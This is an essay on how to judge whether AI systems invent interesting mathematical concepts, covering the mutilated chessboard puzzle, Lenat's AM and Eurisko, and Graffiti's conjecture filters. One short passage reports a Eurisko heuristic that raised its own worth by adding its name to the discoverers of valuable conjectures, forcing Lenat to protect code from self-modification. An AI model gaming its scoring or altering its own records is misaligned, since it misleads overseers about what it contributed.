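# How to judge whether an AI system has invented an interesting mathematical concept

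## What counts as inventing a mathematical concept

Automated mathematical discovery is the use of computer programs to form new mathematical concepts and propose statements about them. It differs from automated theorem proving, in which a program looks for a proof of a statement that someone has supplied. Research on it goes back to the 1970s, when a program called AM started from elementary set theory and arrived at prime numbers. In 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous open statements in mathematics, and people again asked, as they had about AM, whether a machine had come up with an idea of its own.

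To say that a program has invented a concept is to claim that the concept came from the program and that it is worth having. Both claims are harder to establish than the correctness of a proof, which another program can check line by line.

### The mutilated chessboard

*On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a survey of five discovery programs by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, sets out the settled meanings of the basic terms. A concept is a kind of object, property or relation that mathematicians can name and reason with. A definition is one way of stating a concept, and a concept may have several. For example, a prime number can be defined as an integer greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself, or as a positive integer with exactly two positive divisors. A conjecture is a statement about concepts that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A proof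 is an argument that establishes the statement, which then becomes a theorem.

A well-known puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed, with each domino lying on two adjacent squares. Anyone who tries a few placements ends up with squares left over and begins to suspect that no covering exists. That suspicion is a conjecture, and further failed placements do little to settle it. Each domino covers one dark square and one light square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This count proves that no covering exists.

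The puzzle's solution depends on the concept of a square's colour. Real chessboards come coloured, but most people take the colours for decoration, and the puzzle makes just as much sense on a plain grid. There, the solver has to define colour, for instance as the remainder when the sum of a square's row and column numbers is divided by 2.

The computer scientist John McCarthy brought the puzzle into artificial intelligence. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* (1964), he conjectured that it would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs, because the usual proof is hard to translate into the logic they used. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), he used the puzzle to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. This definition concerns the solution, not the psychology of whoever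 found it. He also warned against equating creativity with difficulty.

The puzzle supports the warning, since it can be solved without colour. Shmuel Winograd of IBM counted dominoes row by row. The top row has seven squares, and its horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must stick out into the second row. The same reasoning gives an odd number across each of the seven gaps between rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. Applying the argument to columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total must then be even, but a covering needs 31 dominoes. Winograd offered this as a solution with no creativity, but McCarthy counted it as creative too. A program by Mark Stickel is a better example of an uncreative solution, because it introduced no new concept. It used a plain logical encoding with 256 true-or-false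 variables, one for each square and direction, and settled the question in 5.3 seconds on a computer of the late 1990s.

So a solver with enough computing power does not need a concept for the 8 × 8 board. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) considers larger boards, using proofs in propositional logic, the kind that programs like Stickel's produce. Resolution is a standard rule that combines two known clauses into a third. For an n × n board, however, the length of any resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Compact proofs exist if the proof may also introduce new variables, each defined in terms of the old ones. Such a variable is only an abbreviation and need not stand for anything a mathematician would care to name, but the result shows that definitions can make proofs exponentially shorter.

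### Implicit and explicit concepts

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. (2026) builds a general account on the same example, in which a solver brings prior knowledge to a problem and then searches. Each computation shifts the solver's confidence in some conjecture, and the size of the shift is the information gained. A calculation that moves confidence from 50% to 95% is very informative, even though its outcome was fixed from the start.

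On the chessboard, counting colours changes a solver's belief far more than attempting a covering does, for about the same effort. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a solver thinks there is a 50% chance that a covering exists, and that a single attempt would have a one in a million chance of finding it if it does. After a failed attempt, Bayes' rule lowers the solver's confidence from 50% to 49.999975%. Measured as relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a belief has moved, that change is less than a trillionth of a bit. The colour count lowers confidence from 50% to zero, a change of one bit.

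Asvin G. counts anything that "reshapes a search landscape" as a concept, and he distinguishes two forms. An implicit concept is a learned preference among existing moves. The Go program AlphaGo has many of these. Its neural network assigns probabilities to the legal moves so that the search focuses on promising ones, but the list of legal moves never changes. An explicit concept adds a new move. His main example is Leonhard Euler's solution to the puzzle of the Königsberg bridges, which asks for a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. People had tried many routes. Euler noticed that a walker who enters a landmass must also leave it, so every landmass except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four have an odd number (five, three, three and three). The number of bridges at a landmass, now called the degree of a vertex, made a new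 move available, which is to count the landmasses with odd degree and stop searching if there are more than two.

A concept is good, on this view, to the extent that it raises the information gained per unit of search. Asvin G. lists five properties that contribute:

- Information density: one step in the new vocabulary does the work of many in the old.
- Breadth: the concept helps with a family of problems. One that helps with a single problem is closer to a trick.
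- Decomposability: a hard problem breaks into parts that a solver can check separately.
- Generativity: people can ask questions that they could not have put before.
- Transfer: problems from different fields turn out to share a structure.

Colour does well on density and tolerably on breadth. It rules out a covering whenever the two missing squares have the same colour, and it also shows that a knight cannot tour the whole board from one corner to the opposite one. But dominoes cannot cover some regions that have equal numbers of dark and light squares, and counting colours does not show this. Density is the easiest of the five properties to judge from a single solved problem. Breadth, generativity and transfer show up only when someone applies the concept to other problems. Discovery programs have always had this difficulty. As Colton and colleagues point out, a program often has to estimate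 a concept's interest immediately after forming it, while its true interest may emerge much later.

In the March 2026 version, Asvin G. holds that current AI systems do not take Euler's step. He writes that they still cannot create a new concept while working on a single problem. AlphaGo changes its network only between games. Language models reason with concepts that stay fixed during an episode. AlphaProof, which looks for proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, works within a fixed framework.

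Parts of this position are open to dispute. The same version says that AI systems are not yet proving deep theorems, which the proofs of 2026 have made out of date. The argument from fixed concepts is also weaker than it looks, because a language model can write a definition into its working and use it twenty lines later without any change to its network, and Lean lets its users define whatever they like. McCarthy found a similar problem with colour, which his first logical encoding could not express but which takes one line in set theory. Whether a concept counts as a new move therefore depends on the starting language. Read charitably, Asvin G.'s statement is about what systems do in practice, so evidence can count against it.

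Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, reaches a similar view and says that a system would refute it by proposing a new category of object, rather than a new member of an old one, if the consequences of that proposal later proved its worth. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) presents a possible counterexample, a system of interacting AI agents whose task is to formulate two definitions of the Euler characteristic and relate them. For a solid such as a cube, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. Mathematicians have known it for centuries, so even complete success would leave open where the system got it.

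### Proving, conjecturing and defining

Reports of AI in mathematics often conflate three claims: that a system proved a hard theorem, that it proposed a good conjecture, and that it formed a good concept. A system can do one of these without the others. Stickel's program proved a theorem without forming a concept. The Collatz conjecture, about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1, is famous but needs only school arithmetic to state. A concept can also come before the best statement about it. Once the squares of the board are coloured, it is natural to guess that dominoes can cover the board with any two squares missing exactly when those squares differ in colour. Counting colours shows that the missing squares must differ, but it took a separate argument by Ralph Gomory to show that a covering then always exists.

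In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem from an unpublished paper that he considers his second-best result. Once the preliminaries were in place, the theorem was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a classical conjecture in his field, and it was settling the conjecture that raised his standing among mathematicians. Bessis argues that rewarding mathematicians for settling conjectures did little harm for a long time, because solving a big conjecture practically guaranteed that the solver had made a conceptual advance. With AI, solving one no longer guarantees such an advance.

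Other mathematicians also distinguish solving problems from developing concepts. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a September 2026 open letter in which twenty-five Fields Medal winners called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The mathematics magazine *Plus* (2026) reported on a Fields Medal lecture whose speaker expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at proofs and also at conjectures and insightful definitions. The speaker at least treats these as separate accomplishments.

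Existing tests mainly measure proof. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and had expert referees grade the answers. Seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. The organisers consider discovering conjectures and definitions at least as important as proof, but they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure either kind of discovery.

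Mathematicians do not do these three things in isolation. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, as saying that nobody finds the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to find the problems that require them. A hard proof is therefore a good place to look for a new concept, though its difficulty is poor evidence that it contains one.

### Enumeration and filtering

The easiest way for a program to produce concepts is to generate definitions mechanically and keep a few. It builds the definitions with production rules, which are fixed operations that make a new definition from existing ones, such as composing two functions, inverting a function, or using the same input for both arguments of a function (which turns multiplication into squaring). For example, a program can get from the relation "a divides b" to the prime numbers in two steps. It first applies a rule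 that counts the divisors of each number, then one that keeps the numbers with exactly two.

The rules also produce far too many other definitions. With ten rules that each apply to one definition at a time, a single starting concept leads to 10 definitions after one step, 100 after two and a million after six. Rules that combine two definitions produce many more. Ten such rules, applied to every ordered pair from ten starting concepts, give 10 × 10² = 1,000 definitions in the first round, about ten million in the second and about 10¹⁵ in the third. Many of these will be duplicates, like the two definitions of a prime, but removing them still leaves too many. Proof search has the same problem. Asvin G. notes that a ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step has 100¹⁰ possible paths.

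A program that makes progress in such a space therefore has a selection rule for deciding which candidates to keep or develop. Running the production rules without one is blind enumeration, which can look impressive if someone else does the selecting. If one definition in ten thousand is worth having, a million blindly generated definitions contain about a hundred good ones. The program's maker can then publish the best five, even though the program has no judgment.

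Much of the invention in the chessboard puzzle lies in seeing what the definition of colour is useful for. A square's colour can be computed from its coordinates in two steps, by adding them and taking the remainder on division by 2. A program that combined rules blindly, with those two operations among its ten rules, would produce this within its first 110 definitions, but nothing would distinguish it from the other 109. McCarthy similarly counts the definition of colour as a creative step that does not solve the puzzle by itself. He reserves the name "key step" for the observation that non-overlapping dominoes always cover equally many squares of each colour.

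### Other explanations and how to check them

Suppose, then, that a program has produced a definition that mathematicians admire. Invention would explain this, but so would four other things.

People may have steered the program, since they choose its starting concepts and rules and often intervene during a run or pick the results afterwards. Colton and colleagues quote AM's author as saying that users could "kick AM in one direction or another". Bessis similarly complains that recent systems still needed people to assess the output and throw away the junk.

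A system may find an interesting concept because its search space was rich in them. If prime numbers lie two steps from the starting point, only a very badly designed program would miss them, and the credit belongs to whoever chose the starting point.

The system may have recalled the concept, either from its training data or from something its makers built in. Abouzaid and colleagues found several AI solutions that followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, down to its private terminology and the letters it used as labels, without citing it. But a match with the literature does not prove recall. Bessis discovered that the most original concept of his career was essentially equivalent to an existing construction he had not been thinking of, from a distant branch of mathematics.

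Readers may instead have supplied the meaning afterwards. Bessis says that mathematicians project meaning onto formal symbols. Someone who knows the chessboard puzzle and finds "row plus column, remainder on division by 2" in a program's output will see the whole solution in it, even though the program produced only the formula.

| Competing explanation | Check | Result that would favour invention |
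|---|---|---|
| People steered the program | Trace what the program contributed | The program reaches the concept without intervention, from material that does not already contain it |
| The space was rich in good concepts | Read the selection rule, then compare the system with blind enumeration | Interesting concepts make up a clearly larger share of what the system selects than of what blind enumeration produces |
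| The concept was recalled | Search the training data, the literature and the built-in material | No earlier version turns up, or the system can be shown to have had no access to it |
| Readers supplied the meaning | Ask mathematicians, then follow the concept into use | Judges who do not know its origin rate it highly, and other people use it to do things they could not do before |

The order of the checks is partly logical. An evaluator must know which choices the program made before identifying which selection rule is the program's own, and must identify that rule before comparing it with blind enumeration. The check for recall comes next because a system can easily beat blind enumeration by selecting what it has already seen. Mathematicians' opinions are hard to collect and easy to sway, so it is best to seek them only for concepts that have passed the earlier checks. Use by others comes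 last because it is slow. Gangloff expects a genuinely new concept to be short, to allow proofs of results that nobody could prove before, and to be recognisable only in hindsight, so recognising a concept formed in 2026 may take years.

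## Separating the program's work from its maker's in AM

To identify a program's contribution to a concept, an evaluator lists everything that people supplied: the concepts the program started with, the rules it followed, and whatever anyone typed, chose or corrected during or after the run. The program contributed the rest. The evaluator also needs the full output, because the maker may have reported only the best results.

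AM is a good program to practise on. Douglas Lenat wrote it at Stanford University in 1975 for his doctoral thesis. The thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), includes the program's starting concepts, its rules and a task-by-task summary of one run. But critics could not work out from it exactly how the program reached its results, and Lenat later changed his mind about why the program had succeeded.

### How AM worked

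Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory. He meant them to be concepts that a four-year-old might have. Some were kinds of object, such as sets, lists and bags. A bag is like a set, but it can contain the same element several times. Other concepts were operations on these objects, such as union. A few operations made new operations out of old ones. Compose applies one operation to the result of another, and Invert runs an operation backwards. AM started without numbers and could not prove anything.

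AM stored each concept as a frame, a form with 25 slots that Lenat called facets. The facets included the concept's definition, algorithms for computing it, examples, generalisations, conjectures about it, and a number from 0 to 1000 for its worth. Most facets were blank at the start.

At each step, AM tried to fill in or check one facet of one concept. It did so by following heuristics, which are rules of thumb with a condition and an action. Lenat put their number at 250, while Colton and colleagues count 242. Lenat attached each heuristic to the most general concept it suited, and AM also applied it to every special case of that concept. For example, one heuristic for finding examples of any activity was to run it on random inputs. Another led AM to propose generalising any concept that had very few examples.

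Heuristics could also propose new tasks, each with numerically rated reasons for doing it. AM kept these tasks on an agenda, ordered by priority. According to Colton and colleagues, a task's priority depended on the number of reasons and a weighted sum of their ratings, in which the interest of the concept counted most. AM repeatedly carried out the top task, giving it more time if its reasons were good. The agenda could hold up to 4,000 tasks, and a typical run completed about 200 in an hour of processor time.

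Numbers appeared about 40 tasks into the run that Lenat printed. AM looked for pairs of equal objects and found very few, so a heuristic led it to generalise equality. One of the generalisations was "same size", which holds when two structures have equally many elements. AM then applied Canonize, one of its starting concepts, to "same size" and "equal". Canonize looks for a standard form such that two structures have the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. The standard forms were bags of T's, one for each element, so a bag of five T's could serve as the number 5. Taking the union of two such bags amounted to addition.

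### From divisors to prime numbers

The heuristic that leads to prime numbers is to study the inputs that give a function's smallest or largest outputs, if the outputs can be put in order. For example, one function lists a number's divisors, and these lists can be ordered by length. The list for 12 has six entries (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). The shortest list is for 1, which has only itself as a divisor. The next shortest lists have two entries, and they are the lists for the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on).

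In the printed run, AM reached the primes as follows:

1. It made multiplication from an operation that replaces each element of one bag with a copy of another bag. Three T's and four T's give twelve (task 57).
2. It inverted multiplication. The result assigns to each number all the bags of numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it. For 12 these are {12}, {2, 6}, {3, 4} and {2, 2, 3} (task 90).
3. It merged each number's bags into one collection, which became "divisors of" (task 144).
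4. It defined four new concepts: the numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three (task 149).
5. It looked for examples. No number had zero divisors and only the number 1 had one, so AM lowered the worth of those two concepts. It found plenty of numbers with two divisors and with three (tasks 150 to 154).
6. Every example with three divisors was a perfect square, and its square root always had two divisors. AM raised the worth of both concepts and conjectured that x has two divisors exactly when x² has three (tasks 155 to 161).

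The order of events in the last step counts in AM's favour. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) prints an excerpt covering the same discovery, in which the user types the name "Primes" only after AM has raised the concept's rating, so the program had picked out the primes before anyone told it that they mattered. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a version of the thesis's last chapter, describes another route to the primes. AM found that numbers could be written as sums of smaller numbers, tried the same with products, and collected the exceptions. The exceptions greater than 1 are the primes.

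But the user supplied algorithms as well as a name. AM's own methods for steps 2 and 3 were slow, and in tasks 142 and 146 it got better ones from the user. These may have changed the results as well as the speed. Read literally, step 2 leaves out the number 1, so merging the bags for 13 gives only 13, and a prime should have one divisor. However, the later tasks count two. Either the printed summary is imprecise, or the user's algorithm also corrected AM's definition. Primes would have stood out with either definition, but a reader cannot tell which one was AM's.

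### What the full output looked like

AM started with 115 concepts and had about 300 at the end of a run. Lenat estimated that 25 of the 185 new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers, so by his own grading about one in seven was a winner. *Evaluating AM* similarly reports two hundred new concepts, about two dozen of them significant.

In the handbook article, however, Lenat wrote that AM had defined about three hundred new concepts and that half of them were well known in mathematics. He may have been describing a longer run, or he may have credited AM with the concepts he had given it, since the 115 starting concepts and the 25 winners total 140, close to half of 300. An evaluator with a list of all the concepts and their origins could settle this in minutes.

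AM also produced unsuccessful concepts. One operation tested whether two objects were equal and then inserted the answer, True or False, into a third object. Another composed Compose with itself, and then composed the result with itself. The source file of *Evaluating AM* contains passages that formatting commands keep out of the printed text. One gives a count of two moments of insight in AM's work and about twenty times as many moments of misdirection.

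AM's two most famous conjectures came late in the printed run. In its lists of factorisations, AM found that each number had exactly one bag of primes that multiplied to it. The user renamed this "the unique factorization theorem". AM then did the same with addition and found, for every even number it tried, at least one bag of primes that added up to it. The user renamed this "Goldbach's conjecture".

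Goldbach's conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Without the limit to two primes, the statement is trivial, because any even number is a sum of 2s. The task as printed has no such limit. A footnote to a later task mentions sums of two primes, so AM may have had a restriction that is missing from the summary. Otherwise, AM's statement was trivial, and the user gave it the name of Goldbach's conjecture.

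Lenat also chose which run to present and left out some of its duller tasks. He called it perhaps the best overall run, but noted that AM's best discoveries came from other runs.

Runs ended when the computer's memory was full, but AM's performance had usually begun to decline before that. Lenat blamed the fixed set of heuristics. As AM's concepts moved further from sets, the heuristics he had written gave less guidance, and the program could not write new ones. AM also never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, which it needed to go much further in number theory.

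### Where people entered

Lenat was open about how much he had built into AM. *Evaluating AM* acknowledges that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" the discoveries. In his thesis, he describes collecting heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries, using primes as an example. Primes reduce to divisors plus the rule about extreme values, and divisors reduce to multiplication plus a rule about inverses. It is not very surprising that a program makes a discovery when it runs forwards the rules that were written down to explain it.

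Lenat argued that AM's heuristics were general. He considered it unfair to include one that could help in only one situation, and he pointed out that the same heuristics led to both unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture. The best evidence is an experiment in plane geometry. When Lenat added concepts such as point, line, angle and triangle, but no new heuristics, AM derived the congruence and similarity of triangles. That would be hard to explain if the heuristics had been designed only to lead AM to the primes. But Lenat also wrote that he had added some heuristics to correct a specific problem and that AM never used some of the others. A count of how often each heuristic fired, and in which discoveries, would show how general they were in practice.

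Removing an ingredient is another way to measure its contribution, and Lenat tried this several times. When he deleted the concept of equality, AM never arrived at numbers and spent its time on dull variations of its data structures. When he instead reset the worth of all 115 starting concepts to 200, wiping out his own opinion of them, AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long. So his ratings mostly saved time, whereas at least one of his concepts was indispensable. (He also had AM choose its tasks at random, which is a test of the selection rule.)

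Help during a run is harder to assess. Lenat wrote that AM received no help from the user in its best run, yet the printed summary records that the user supplied an algorithm three times, for square roots, factorisations and divisors. He seems to have counted only guidance on what to study as help. But a faster algorithm produces more examples, and AM's judgments depended on examples.

The user also named several concepts and conjectures. Lenat described this as a convenience for the person watching. Colton and colleagues disagree, arguing that naming a concept marked it as interesting to AM. That interest could then spread, because 33 of the 43 heuristics for judging concepts passed on interest from somewhere else. For example, one rated a concept as interesting if it was closely related to a very interesting concept. A user who named the primes could have raised the ratings of their squares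 and sums, and of whatever AM made from those.

It is unclear how much difference this made. In the handbook excerpt, AM gives three reasons for the task that follows the naming of the primes, and none of them mentions the name. *Evaluating AM* estimates that the best possible guidance would make AM two or three times as fast. It also reports that a user who told AM to prefer sets to numbers got only elementary facts about finite sets. Lenat does not report repeating the best run without any naming, which would be the obvious test.

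The heuristic about extreme values also picks out numbers with unusually many divisors. AM defined the class of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number (1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24 and so on) and found a regularity in their prime factors. Lenat had expected nothing from these numbers, but after the run he developed a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915 and found the same regularity.

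*Evaluating AM* proposes that an idea should count as new only if neither the program's author nor its user knew it beforehand, since the author might unconsciously build in a path to a familiar idea and the user might unconsciously steer towards it. The highly divisible numbers are a better case for AM than the primes because they meet this standard and the primes do not. But the same chapter concedes that AM could not develop its best ideas on its own. AM produced the definition and the first observation, and Lenat developed the theory.

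### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, a paper with the subtitle "a case study in AI methodology", used the program to illustrate a wider complaint. They argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without always stating the theory behind them clearly, which left other researchers with no stable base to build on. AM performed impressively, but its techniques were obscure. Their particular objections concerned the gap between the thesis and the program, and Lenat answered them one by one:

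- **The control loop.** Lenat had presented AM as a simple cycle of taking the top task and carrying it out, but the thesis did not make clear how the rules for suggesting new tasks fitted in. He explained that they sat in a separate list, and that AM ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task fell below a certain level.
- **Rules that refer to other rules.** Some heuristics had conditions such as "after trying to…", which no rule could check by itself. Lenat replied that AM ran the relevant rules in order and then ran them again, keeping a record of what each had achieved.
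- **The number of rules.** The thesis listed more than 240 heuristics, but the program often combined several of them in one block of code. Lenat accepted that AM had only about 150 rules in this sense, and that some of them were very large.
- **Unexplained steps.** The thesis passed over some operations as "hacks". Lenat answered that these contained knowledge about the programming language and nothing specific to mathematics. They belonged to the part of AM that wrote and tested small programs, which he now called a fundamental source of its power.

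Lenat admitted some sloppiness, but he argued that his thesis could not be too bad if his critics had guessed most of the right answers. He strongly agreed with their general point and wished only that they had criticized someone else's program.

His answers clarify how AM ran but make it harder to say what produced its discoveries. His last answer means that the thesis described the heuristics at length but said little about a component that mattered at least as much. And if the listed rules did not correspond to separate pieces of the program, nobody could count each one's contributions. *Evaluating AM* had already called such a count a worthwhile experiment but explained that the interwoven code made it impractical.

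For decades outsiders could not check AM's code. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding it in a public archive in November 2023, although Lenat had said he kept no copy. The AM files date from around 1977 and may differ from the version behind the thesis, but readers can now compare the printed rules with actual code.

### Lenat's changing explanations

In the thesis, Lenat attributed AM's success to its heuristics and its failure to the lack of new ones. He therefore spent the following years building Eurisko, a program to discover heuristics as well as concepts. It went badly at first, because the operations that had turned good mathematical concepts into other good ones produced useless results when applied to good heuristics.

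This led Lenat to a different explanation, which he set out in *EURISKO* in 1983. AM defined each concept by a short program in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by altering or combining these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a definition of a list of lists, which also makes sense. Because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, many useful mathematical concepts are very short Lisp programs, and small changes to one often produce another. AM had been searching among short Lisp programs, and Lenat wrote that its success now looked "more like a fluke".

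The new account also explains why the program stalled. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to a long program rarely produce anything useful. Eurisko provides some support for this. Its early heuristics were large blocks of code, and it began to produce good new ones after Lenat broke them into pieces averaging three lines instead of sixty. But he changed many other things during those six years, so this was not a controlled test.

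In the same paper he played down AM's discovery of arithmetic because the program had started with bags, the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetical operations. AM did not start with numbers, but it already had the material for them in a convenient form. Anyone listing its starting concepts should therefore also look at how it stored them.

Lenat and Brown developed this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which appeared in the same journal issue as Ritchie and Hanna's critique. They asked where the meaning of a machine-made concept "really resides". The question is fair for AM, because its definition of a prime was a few lines of code until a person recognised it.

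By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation. *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987) quotes a paper in which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum said that both programs had lacked "a massive fraction of consensus reality", meaning the everyday knowledge that people share. Dietterich objected that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three explanations, so more than ten years after AM, researchers still did not know why it had worked. He was testing a rival hypothesis, that AM's operations generated a space already dense in interesting concepts.

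How we explain AM's results affects who gets the credit. If the heuristics were responsible, AM succeeded by applying Lenat's judgment in situations he had not foreseen, which is at least a kind of discovery. If AM succeeded because of the fit with Lisp, much of the credit belongs to the language's designers, and Lenat did thank McCarthy. The need for broad knowledge explains AM's limits better than its successes, because AM found the primes without such knowledge.

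### A provenance record for language-model systems

In 1981, Eurisko designed the winning fleet for a national wargame tournament. Every morning, Lenat had looked through its results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, but showed no calculation to support the split.

Eurisko recorded who or what created each concept, when, and how. One of its heuristics reached nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, so Lenat had to put part of the code where the program could not change it. Any system that can edit its own files needs the same protection for its records.

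The items on AM's list all have counterparts in a system built on a language model:

| Item | In AM | In a language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 115 concepts, with their definitions and ratings | The model version, all prompts and standing instructions, and any papers, examples or code libraries supplied |
| Rules | The heuristics and the priority formula, as actual code | The code that calls the model, scores its answers and decides which to pursue |
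| Interventions | Names, algorithms and changes to a concept's worth | Complete transcripts, with the author and time of every message |
| Discarded attempts | The losers, the omitted tasks and the other runs | Every failed or abandoned attempt, with who or what rejected it |
| Later work | Lenat's theory of highly divisible numbers | Every human edit between the model's output and the published text |

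Transcripts need to include casual remarks. A mathematician who writes "the second idea looks promising" is choosing which idea to pursue, as AM's users may have done by naming a concept, and everything the model produces afterwards may build on that choice. With the full transcript, an evaluator can rerun the system from that point without the remark. Several reruns are needed because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

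Discarded attempts show how much selection went into a result. If the system chose the result by a fixed rule, the selection counts as the system's work, provided nobody changed the rule after seeing the candidates.

Even a small human edit to the wording can supply the idea. For example, a mathematician who renames the chessboard formula "colour" before publication hints at the solution, and only the record would show that the name did not come from the model.

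Lenat could print all of AM's starting concepts, but nobody can list the concepts a language model learned in training. So even if a transcript shows that no person suggested the concept, the model may have learned it in training.

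## Hand-written measures of interestingness in Graffiti and HR

The next check is to read the system's selection rule, which shows which features its makers chose to reward. An evaluator can then work out which dull candidates would score well, because any candidate with those features will pass, whatever its other faults.

AM's rule is hard to read because Lenat spread it over dozens of heuristics and mixed them into the rest of the code. Two later programs have simpler rules. Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s, proposes inequalities in graph theory. HR, which Simon Colton began in the late 1990s, forms concepts in number theory, graph theory and algebra. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) groups the three programs because they all scored their output with hand-designed measures.

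### How Graffiti filters its conjectures

A graph is a set of vertices (points) and edges, each joining two vertices. An invariant is a number that depends only on which vertices share an edge, such as the largest degree (the number of edges at a vertex). Some invariants take a very long time to compute for large graphs. One is the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices in which no two share an edge. Graph theorists therefore value inequalities that bound an invariant that is hard to compute by easier ones, and Graffiti proposes such inequalities.

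Fajtlowicz supplied the invariants and a stock of example graphs. According to DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, the 1980s version combined about 20 selected invariants and the number 1 into formulas of the form I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K or I + J ≤ K + L. It discarded any formula that failed for a stored graph. Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session. When someone refuted a conjecture, he added the counterexample and ran the program again.

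Far too many true formulas remained, and more than half of Graffiti was filters for removing trivial ones. One filter deleted inequalities that followed from two others. The "echo" filter rejected a conjecture about a special class of graphs if it also held for a wider class. The "beagle" filter rejected conjectures whose two sides were too alike, which it judged by placing the invariants in a family tree and counting the steps between them. The smallest and largest degree were two steps apart, while the largest degree and the length of the shortest cycle in the complement (the graph with edges and non-edges swapped) were five apart.

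Around 1991 Fajtlowicz replaced most of these filters with one rule, the Dalmatian heuristic. The user picks an invariant to bound, such as the independence number α. Suppose the program has already kept the lower bounds r₁, …, rₖ. It accepts a new bound q if two conditions hold:

- q(G) > max{r₁(G), …, rₖ(G)} for at least one stored graph G, so the new bound adds information.
- α(G) ≥ q(G) for every stored graph G, so nothing in stock refutes it.

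Colton and colleagues write the first condition with "≤" for upper bounds, which would admit a new bound that only matches an old one. DeLaVina, who worked on this version as Fajtlowicz's student, says the condition requires a closer bound.

### The Dalmatian heuristic on three graphs

The table gives the independence numbers of a triangle, a star (one central vertex joined to three others) and a cycle of six vertices, along with the values of five candidates for a lower bound. The distance between two vertices is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter is the largest distance. The radius is the smallest number r for which some vertex lies within r steps of all the others. The residue comes from a repeated step that puts the degrees in decreasing order, deletes the first one, d, and subtracts 1 from each of the next d. When only zeros remain, the residue is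 the number of zeros. The star's degrees are 3, 1, 1, 1, which become 0, 0, 0, so its residue is 3.

| | Triangle | Star | Six-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence number** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average distance | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Half the diameter | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Radius | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest degree | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Residue | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the candidates arrive in this order, the program proceeds as follows:

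1. Average distance has no rivals yet and is never too large, so the program keeps it.
2. Half the diameter is smaller than the average distance on all three graphs. The program rejects it without asking whether it is true.
3. The radius gives a better bound on the six-cycle (3 against 1.8) and is never too large. The program keeps it, along with the average distance, which is still better on the star.
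4. The largest degree would improve the bounds for the triangle and the star, but it is false for the triangle, where it gives 2 and the independence number is 1.
5. The residue improves the bound for the star from 1.5 to 3, and the program keeps it. Average distance is now no longer the best bound on any graph, so the program moves it to a reserve list, in case someone refutes the residue bound.

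The larger of the radius and the residue now equals the independence number on all three graphs, so the program stops. Its list amounts to a further conjecture that this equation holds for every graph, which is false. If each of three vertices is joined to each of three others, the independence number is 3, but the radius and residue are both 2. Adding that graph would restart the search.

All three bounds that the program accepted are real Graffiti conjectures that mathematicians have since proved. Fan Chung proved the one about average distance, which the rule demotes in this example. The rule measures whether a bound improves on the others for the stored graphs, so a deep theorem can fail while a contrived formula passes by fitting one awkward graph. In one of DeLaVina's demonstrations, the program accepted a bound that adds a distance to the reciprocal of the remainder from dividing the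 number of vertices by the largest degree in the complement.

### How much of Graffiti's output was interesting

DeLaVina reran the 1980s version of Graffiti on 164 graphs and 19 invariants. It found 52 inequalities that held for all 164 graphs and kept 23, of which she counted six as interesting. At one setting, the beagle filter cut the 23 to ten, including four of the six interesting ones, which raised the interesting share from 26% to 40%. The two interesting conjectures it removed were both easy to prove.

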